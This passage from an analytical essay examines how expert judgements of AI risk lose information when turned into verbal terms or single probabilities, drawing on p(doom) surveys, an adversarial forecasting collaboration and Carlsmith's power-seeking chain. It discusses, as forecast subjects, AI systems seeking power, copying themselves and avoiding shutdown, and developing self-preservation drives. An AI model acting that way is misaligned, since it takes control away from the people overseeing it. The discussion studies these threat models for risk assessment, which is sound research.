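Dhami and Mandel argue that words lose more than numbers do, although a defender of words could object that numbers leave out direction, advice and tact. People use on average no more than about ten terms for likelihood, too few to distinguish many levels, and readers interpret phrases meant for chances below 10% as much higher chances. When people receive probabilities as words, they average and multiply them less accurately and more often admit to guessing. Numbers can be scored after the event, and people who receive forecasts generally prefer numbers when a decision matters.

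Dhami and Mandel argue that readers who are bad with numbers are also worse than others at interpreting words for likelihood, since people with better number skills distinguish more clearly between the meanings of verbal terms. This is their answer to the usual defence of words, that many readers are bad with numbers. In the NATO experiment, participants with weaker number skills agreed less with the table.

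They also see the extra meanings of phrases as a danger. A speaker can use a phrase's direction to push a reader towards a decision without openly recommending it, or use tact to hide bad news. This flexibility helps the speaker but may leave the reader with less information.

Dhami and Mandel's case for numbers is strong if the purpose is to tell someone how likely an event is, but weaker if the purpose is to learn how the expert sees the situation, because direction and changes of mind are evidence of that. Windschitl and Wells also found that words sometimes predict people's choices better than numbers do. Dhami and Mandel accept that words work well in everyday conversation, and that precise figures may misrepresent a problem with many uncertainties.

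Their argument also supports asking experts for numbers, which is different from having someone else translate the experts' words afterwards. If the evaluator says "unlikely" and a coder writes 20%, the record loses the direction of her phrase and still doesn't contain her own probability. An interviewer can ask her for it in a minute, but a coder with only the transcript has to guess.

### Three unlikely steps

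Errors in assigning probabilities to single words grow when an analyst multiplies those probabilities. Suppose the evaluator tells an interviewer that a hospital shutdown would take three steps, each of them "unlikely": a gang gets the model to cooperate, the company's monitoring misses the work, and the hospital fails to stop the attack. The evaluator judges each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened, so an analyst can multiply the three probabilities.

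One analyst codes "unlikely" as 10% and another as 30%:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Both figures are within the middle half of answers in the 2019 survey, so neither is unusual. The analysts differ by a factor of 3 on each word, so after three steps their results differ by a factor of 3³ = 27. With five steps the factor would be 243. Random errors would partly cancel out along the chain, but an analyst who assigns too high a probability to "unlikely" the first time will probably do so every time.

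If a shutdown would cost €500 million, the first analyst expects to lose €500,000 a year and the second €13.5 million. The safeguard discussed earlier pays for itself if the chance of a shutdown is above 2.4%, so the second analyst would buy it and the first would not, even though they have read the same transcript and do not disagree about AI.

A fixed table would not settle the matter, because the official ranges are wide:

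| Source of the range | "Unlikely" | Three unlikely steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kent (1964) | 20% to 40% | 0.8% to 6.4% |
| IPCC (2010) | 0% to 33% | 0% to 3.6% |
| NATO (2016) | 10% to 40% | 0.1% to 6.4% |
| European Food Safety Authority (2018) | 10% to 33% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 2019 online survey, middle half of answers | 10% to 30% | 0.1% to 2.7% |

Every range in the last column includes 2.4%, so none of them tells the company whether to buy the safeguard.

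Someone who reads only the words may also miss that a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. On NATO's table, three "likely" steps have a combined probability of anywhere from 22% to 73%, so the whole scenario could be "unlikely", an "even chance" or "likely".

When two financial analysts both call a profit "rather likely", people tend to conclude that it is "quite likely", but when the analysts give numbers, people tend to average them. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) likewise reports that two forecasts in words lead people to more extreme estimates than two forecasts in numbers. Whether the forecasts are in words or numbers, a more extreme estimate than either forecaster gave is justified only if each has separate evidence.

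### Language models as coders

Researchers can now ask a language model to put a number on every phrase about likelihood in an interview transcript. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 such words and phrases into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people, and almost always gave 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, their numbers were generally somewhat higher than people's. This gap may be about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak.

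The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. Three "possible" steps would multiply to 13% with the models' figure and 5% with the human one. Neither figure is a safe choice, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about 50%, so the average of 37% describes few of them. An expert may also use the word as Kent wanted, to mean that nobody can give the odds, in which case any number misreports her view.

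Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models converted consistently between numbers and phrases. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then separately asked what number that phrase stood for. If a model turned 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, the error was 7. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse.

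Asking the models for reasons usually made each one's answers more consistent, but it also made the models differ more from one another. One small model, asked to explain the number it gave for "almost certain", sometimes estimated the chance that anyone would type the question, and answered 1%. A researcher who reads only the numbers would miss this mistake.

The models interpreted "likely" and "unlikely" more consistently than people did. The human averages for the two words add up to 85%, not 100%. If "likely" means 70%, then "unlikely" means 15%. An expert who thinks it "likely that the monitoring will work" would seem to put the chance of failure at 30%, but if she called it "unlikely that the monitoring will fail", she would seem to put it at 15%. The models' averages add up to about 96%, so a model would code the two sentences almost alike. That is more logical, but it may not match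 what the speaker meant.

A good model could remove the disagreement between the two analysts above, since it would give "unlikely" much the same number in every transcript. But if one expert uses "unlikely" for 10% and another for 30%, the model would code both alike, and the results would look more reliable than they are. The same limit applies when models produce the words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to choose phrases from a fixed table, based on how people, on average, interpret 35 expressions. This makes the models' usage consistent, but readers still interpret the phrases differently.

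Real transcripts are harder to convert into numbers than the words in this test, which the models saw without surrounding sentences. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement they classify as true than when it accompanies one they classify as false. People do this too, but much less. A model that converts an expert's remark about whether AI systems will escape human control into a probability could therefore shift that probability towards its own estimate.

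## What is lost when a whole account becomes one number?

When an expert states her own probability, others don't have to guess it from her words. But the number can still leave out most of what she thinks, because people with very different accounts of a danger can arrive at the same figure.

### Two experts who both say 10%

Suppose a government asks an AI researcher and a biosecurity specialist how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least a million people before 2050. Both answer 10%.

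The researcher worries that capable AI agents will form goals that nobody gave them. She thinks this is 20% likely, and puts the chance of the disaster at 45% if it happens and 1.25% if it does not. The specialist expects the harm to come from misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. He puts the chance of the disaster at 10% whether or not agents form their own goals.

The formula for total probability shows how both arrive at the same answer. D stands for the disaster and A for agents forming their own aims:

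P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + P(not A) × P(D | not A)

Researcher: 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

Specialist: 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10

The specialist's sum assumes that he also thinks A is 20% likely, but he would get 10% with any other value.

Now suppose both experts learn whether capable agents form aims of their own. The researcher moves to 45% if they do and 1.25% if they don't, while the specialist stays at 10% either way. The researcher's original 10% is a weighted average of her estimates for the two possibilities, and she expects to give it up as soon as she finds out which is true.

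The 10% is enough for some purposes. An insurer pricing cover for the disaster today, for example, needs only the total chance. But the two experts' estimates combine to 10% under any of the usual rules, so a panel report that gave only that figure would suggest that they agreed.

### What the 10% leaves out

The clearest loss is the causal pathway, the chain of events that leads to the harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes several ways in which humanity could die out after AI takes over the world's important decisions. Extinction could follow at once, or much later, through a chance event or because the AI had gained a new ability. Two people might both put the probability of extinction at 10%, one fearing the immediate kind and the other the delayed kind. If humanity survived for ten years after a takeover, only the first would find that very reassuring.

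Experts also take conditions for granted. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the chance of human extinction this century from the chance of extinction once transformative AI exists, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose an expert thinks such machines are 50% likely to arrive this century and extinction is 20% likely if they do, ignoring other causes. She could truthfully answer "20%" or "10%", depending on whether she assumes the machines arrive.

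Experts can also define the harm differently. A 10% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of human extinction both appear as 10% in a table of estimates, although extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people.

A bare number omits the strength of the evidence behind it, which affects how far new results should move it. Suppose two evaluators both say that a model will obey a certain dangerous request 10% of the time. The first has tried the request 1,000 times, and the model obeyed 100 times. The second has tried it ten times, and the model obeyed once. They then run ten more tests together, and the model refuses every time. Adding these results lowers the first evaluator's estimate to 9.9% (100 in 1,010) and the second's to 5% (one in 20).

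Readers who don't know what evidence would change an expert's probability can't tell when it is out of date. Officials could keep quoting the AI researcher's 10% for years after experiments had raised her estimate to 45%. If they knew which results would move her to 45% and which to 1.25%, they would also know which experiments to fund.

Finally, a single number doesn't show which action the judgement supports. Suppose the government can fund only one of two programmes. One would halve the danger from agents with their own aims, and the other would halve the danger from misuse, for instance by restricting laboratory supplies. The table is based on the assumption that the researcher's 45% comes entirely from agents' aims and her 1.25% entirely from misuse.

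| Programme | Researcher's chance of disaster | Specialist's chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Halve the danger from agents' own aims | 5.5% | 10% |
| Halve the danger from misuse | 9.5% | 5% |

The experts would give opposite advice. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on AI safety. If they are right, the probability still doesn't help us choose what to spend the money on.

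### The case of p(doom)

A real counterpart to this 10% in public debate about AI is p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts it at effectively zero. It is often unclear whether people who give such different figures are answering the same question. Growiec and Prettner write that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. But Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of figures from interviews, surveys and social media, carries a warning that definitions, time spans and assumed conditions all vary.

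The chart's compilers therefore group people by their reasoning. The four groups range from people who think controlling AI from the outside is enough to people who think nobody can make AI systems reliably share human aims. This grouping is more informative than a ranking by percentage, although the compilers have to infer each person's reasoning from public remarks. A grouping based on control may suit the AI researcher better than the biosecurity specialist, who fears what people will do with AI. Growiec and Prettner similarly acknowledge that their focus on AI takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the specialist's entire 10% would fall outside their analysis.

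### What separates concerned from unconcerned experts?

Field surveyed 111 people with research or work experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind their disagreement about AI risk. Most worked at universities, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Participants rated how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain technical terms. Field did not report p(doom) figures for them.

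The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

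| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

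The three professions nearly agreed about whether such drives will emerge. They disagreed much more about whether people could still turn the systems off, so their dispute may be more about human control than about the drives AI systems will have.

Unconcerned experts also knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

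Field's data support this explanation only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage about AI, in most cases a warning about its dangers, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

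Field's survey shows that verbal answers can also hide information. In his sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares total 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. They may think that the true risk is 1% and that other people put it at 20%, but we can't tell without numerical estimates.

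### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the unfamiliarity explanation more thoroughly, though on far fewer people. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

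For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could state the other's main arguments well. Yet the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk. Their original estimates had evidently assumed a weaker response, which nobody could have known from the numbers alone.

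Unfamiliarity therefore explains little of the gap between these two groups. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to the academics and engineers in Field's survey, many of whom had never looked at the arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They also asked about less extreme harms, and the gap between the groups' answers depended heavily on the question.

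| Event | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (end of the project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of a list of bad outcomes from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a large fall in human well-being. A journalist could truthfully report the skeptics' view of AI risk as 0.12% or as 30%. Much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic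 by 2450.

The groups also differed over how AI might cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median probabilities were 12% for AI causing it intentionally, 3% for AI causing it unintentionally and 0.5% for people misusing AI. The skeptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. The concerned group rated misuse the least likely pathway and the skeptics rated it the most likely, although the skeptics' figures are so small that their order may mean little.

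Participants who gave similar probabilities could also have different dangers in mind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the project, notes that people within each group disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely. It does not establish how much these disagreements affected their forecasts.

### Do conditional probabilities and written reasons solve the problem?

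Defenders of numbers can reply that experts can give ranges and conditional probabilities as well as a single figure, and can publish their rationales. Readers can already tell from the AI researcher's 20%, 45% and 1.25% what she fears and what would change her mind.

The adversarial collaboration is a good test of this reply because participants gave conditional probabilities for dozens of possible events. They estimated how likely each event was to happen by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then used the law of total probability to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table shows four of the events.

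| If this happens by 2030 | Skeptics' median (0.1% at the start) | Concerned median (25% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue what people want | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| Company investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 0.05% | 10% |

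These answers contain much that the original 0.1% and 25% did not. For example, a theoretical solution would remove most of the concerned group's worry but leave the median skeptic's estimate unchanged. The numbers also give the size of each change.

Some participants resembled the invented biosecurity specialist. One skeptic, called Flint in the report, thought it 75% likely that an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model car by 2030. Flint put the chance of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not this happened. A concerned participant, called Yael, would have moved from 17.5% to 21%.

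The formula also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would move her to 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for her entire 0.1%. This partly explains why no single question was expected to resolve much of the disagreement. One of the best questions, about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

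But the conditional figures could be understood only with the participants' written reasons. The concerned group's median stayed at 25% if testers found AI with those abilities, although some members would worry more, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, and others would worry less, because people would have caught the danger in time. Ten of the 22 participants thought the risk of catastrophe would be higher if the world economy grew by over 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Some took such fast growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

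A conditional probability can also be ambiguous. Suppose an expert says that catastrophe is more likely if the US government passes strict AI laws. She may think that the laws would do harm, or that the government would pass them only if AI had already become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the rationales that most participants were judging what an event would reveal about the world rather than what it would cause. They therefore warn against treating the forecasts as advice about which events would be good or bad. For instance, the table above does not show that cutting investment in AI would reduce the concerned group's estimate of the risk to 10%.

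Some evidence also suggests that the figures were unstable. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if two AI incidents killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes on the question. When they later spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so an event that had first seemed to raise the risk now seemed to lower it. In the longer exercise, one concerned participant said 90% and another said 6%. Concerned participants had also often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet a few lowered them substantially when governments began to pay attention to AI risk.

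The repairs available for the six losses are not equally good:

| What a single number leaves out | What can restore it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The causal pathway | A separate estimate for each pathway | How each step leads to the next |
| The conditions assumed | Conditional probabilities | Conditions so familiar that nobody mentions them |
| The definition of the harm | An exact question | Serious harms that fall outside the wording |
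| The strength of the evidence | A range and a list of the evidence used | Flaws in the evidence that the expert has not noticed |
| The signs that would change the expert's mind | Conditional probabilities for named events | Surprises, and combinations of events |
| The action implied | Estimates with and without each measure | Costs, side effects and what people value |

An exact definition is probably the easiest way to recover some of what a single number leaves out, since the organisers write it once for everyone. Conditional probabilities recover more but soon become impractical. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for any forecasts that assumed several events at once.

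Written rationales can partly restore all six. But a good rationale is a narrative judgement, so this part of the reply concedes that the account is needed. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the collaboration's leaders, accepted that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on analysts who explain the important mechanisms. He also argued that it is much harder to discuss how far people disagree without a set of probabilities to refer to. The collaboration supports both points, since the figures revealed a 250-fold gap and interpreting it required the written reasons.

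### Hazards and options that nobody names

None of these repairs helps with a danger the expert has not thought of. Kutej and Rass call it "ignorance" when people do not recognise, or cannot describe, the relevant outcomes or how they would come about. An expert in this position cannot give a meaningful probability or even a range.

The formula for total probability does not solve this problem, even though "not A" covers everything except A. The AI researcher's 1.25% formally includes every disaster that could happen without agents forming their own aims, but she can hardly have weighed the ones she has never imagined, and the figure gives nobody a reason to prepare for them. Adding a few percentage points for the unknown might make her total more realistic, but it would not identify the dangers.

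Whoever writes the questions also decides what can be given a number. Participants and organisers in the adversarial collaboration suggested about 250 ideas for revealing questions, but only a few dozen became forecasts. The survey on outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which found the most agreement between the groups, took place because a participant suggested it. Some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which did not fit neatly into any of the prepared questions.

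In an interview with Flynn (2026), in *Beyond Quantification*, the law professor Sylvie Delacroix raises a similar concern about AI tools for doctors and teachers. She argues that if a tool can communicate only measurable uncertainty, ethical doubts and doubts about the particular situation will come to seem less important. A questionnaire that accepts only percentages might affect experts in the same way, but her argument is about software and does not establish this.

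Accounts can leave out options too. The lung specialists who thought aloud about their patient never mentioned giving the drug without a biopsy. An interviewer who asks about other options is more likely to notice such a gap than someone using a fixed questionnaire. Suppose a company asks its panel for the chance of a hospital shutdown if it releases its model now and if it waits three months. The panel may answer both questions carefully, and the company may choose the option with the lower figure. But if nobody suggests releasing the model now without its coding tools, the panel won't estimate the risk of that option, even if it would have been the safest of the three.

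## How do stories and question wording change the number an expert gives?

Experts can't estimate the probability of a danger nobody has thought of, but describing a danger changes how likely it seems. A detailed story tends to raise an estimate, while splitting the same story into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower it. Small changes to a question can also shift the answer, sometimes by decades when experts are asked to predict a date.

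### How a story raises an estimate

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about possible events in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second group's averaged 0.47% (geometric means).

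An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both contains a suspension. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the combination more probable the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman, who described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), suggest that people found it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion, and that this fairly high conditional probability raised their estimate for the two events together.

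Adding a motive has a similar effect. In the same article, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by how likely they were. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the killing was described with a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. Yet the motive rules out killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability. A forecast that an AI system will copy itself to another computer "to avoid being switched off" may also seem more credible because it includes a motive.

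The Istanbul forecasters who read about Poland may have learned from the question of a route to a suspension that the others had overlooked. In that case, the lower number was the mistaken one. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The effect was also smaller when the added cause was obvious. The estimated probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption rose only from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question mentioned a dramatic price increase.

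But people make the same mistake even when they see both versions, so lack of imagination doesn't explain everything. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, which broke the link between the two facts, 29% made the mistake.

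*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy, warns that this fallacy could make elaborate predictions about the future seem more believable than they should. People may correct themselves when they compare a long version with a short one, but published scenarios seldom include a short version.

### Imagining and explaining

Making up a story about an event can make it seem more likely, just as reading a persuasive one can. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) had students read a patient's case history and explain why he might later have done something, such as taking his own life or joining the Peace Corps. The students then learned that nobody knew what had happened to him. They still rated the event they had explained as more likely than other students did.

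How easily people can picture an event also affects how likely they think it is. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined catching it thought infection more likely than those who only read about it, if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made infection seem less likely. Asking experts to imagine AI risks may therefore raise their estimates for risks that are easy to picture, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, relative to those that are harder to picture, such as a slow loss of human influence over many institutions.

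### Unpacking an event into cases

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why descriptions matter. They argue that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

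Naming the cases that make up an event, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually raises the probability people give it because it reminds them of possibilities they had neglected. In one of their experiments, students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

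Suppose the evaluator's support is 4 for "a hospital shutdown" and 96 for "no shutdown", so her estimate is 4%. If a colleague reminds her that criminals could use stolen passwords, trick an employee or break in through a supplier, support for a shutdown might rise to 7, which would raise her estimate to 7/103, or about 6.8%. If the colleague instead lists ways an attack could fail, and support for "no shutdown" rises to 196, her estimate falls to 2%. The company would buy the safeguard discussed earlier if her estimate were 6.8% but not if it were 2%, even if she already knew everything on both lists.

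Specialists make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked doctors about a patient admitted with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) later showed that unpacking an event into untypical cases can instead lower its judged probability. People think death from disease is less likely when the question lists a few uncommon diseases "or any other disease" than when it just says "disease". A questionnaire that illustrates AI catastrophe with far-fetched examples could therefore get lower probabilities than one with no examples.

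### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Organizations often use scenarios to make experts more open-minded. Philip Tetlock tested this practice in the 1990s on specialists forecasting the futures of Canada and Japan. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For Canada, the main question was whether Quebec would leave. The specialists estimated the probabilities of several possible futures, then worked through detailed scenarios for how each might come about.

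The scenarios made experts take more possibilities seriously, but the experts raised the probability of one future without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures summed to more than 1. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were open-minded enough to find something plausible in every story. Foxes had otherwise forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

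If an expert's probabilities for mutually exclusive futures add up to more than 100%, an analyst can scale them down. For example, estimates of 50%, 40% and 40% total 130%, so dividing each by 1.3 gives about 38%, 31% and 31%. This works only if the analyst has asked about every possible future. An analyst who asks only for the probability of a single AI disaster, straight after a workshop on how it could happen, has no total to compare with 100%.

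### How splitting a story into steps lowers the estimate

Multiplication is the standard defence against a persuasive story. If a disaster requires six things to happen and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole is:

0.80⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%

At 70% for each step it is only 12%.

However, the same arithmetic can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that he had behaved like a pundit. A single outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver used 50% at every stage even though success at one should have made success at the next much more likely.

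The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
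| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Critics objected to the structure as well as the numbers, partly because people find it hard to judge later steps. To estimate the fifth step, a forecaster must imagine a world in which unsafe AI has already done great damage and revise her other beliefs to fit. If she still pictures today's world, her number will probably be too low. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

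*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a cautious expert gives 80% to each of six steps that should get 95%. When she multiplies them, she gets 26% instead of 74%.

The choice of chain also affects the estimate. Carlsmith's steps describe one route to catastrophe, so the risk from terrorists misusing AI would have to be added. Someone could also reverse the chain and list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control. At 80% each, humanity would have a 26% chance of staying in control and a 74% chance of losing it. Tversky and Kahneman noticed a related bias in which thinking in scenarios makes a plan's success, reached through a chain of likely steps, seem more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways.

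These objections show that multiplying probabilities can mislead, but not that Carlsmith's total was too low, since his estimates for the individual steps could just as well have been too high. Splitting the argument into steps does at least let critics see where they disagree. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky, put the total above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

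Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in 2022. In 2023 he published superforecasters' estimates for the same premises, and their total was lower than his. His 65% for the first premise looks low beside newer surveys, in which AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task well before 2070. Raising it to 95% would lift his original total only to about 7.5% if the other probabilities stayed the same. Those should probably change too, because there is less time to make such machines safe if they arrive early.

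Breaking a judgement into parts remains popular. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose that companies replace overall estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested a system for bias. They cite forecasting research to argue that breaking judgements up this way improves accuracy. Their method adds up scores, so a long list of factors does not shrink the result as multiplying probabilities would, but the total is not a probability.

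### "Tasks" and "occupations"

The largest wording effects in AI forecasting come from surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 editions. The researchers asked when unaided machines could do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when this would be true of every occupation. In both questions, they told respondents to consider only whether it would be feasible, not whether anyone would do it.

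Researchers ran the newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports its results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the year by which respondents as a group thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
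| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Experts' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are still several decades apart, although the gap has shrunk since 2022. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, because occupations are made up of tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about occupations produced later dates, and the difference between the words "tasks" and "occupations" may not be the only cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to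 be automated. Support theory may explain the later dates, since naming difficult jobs brings to mind reasons why full automation would take a long time.

Reports of the surveys can change the wording again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap to show how much framing matters, but describes the "tasks" question as being about machines that match a typical human in most professions. That is a much easier target than beating people at every task. A reader of the review could reasonably conclude that the two groups gave different dates because they were asked about very different events.

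### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the format of the answer. Half the respondents estimated the chance of an event within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Forecasting researchers call these the probability format and the quantile format. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares the two.

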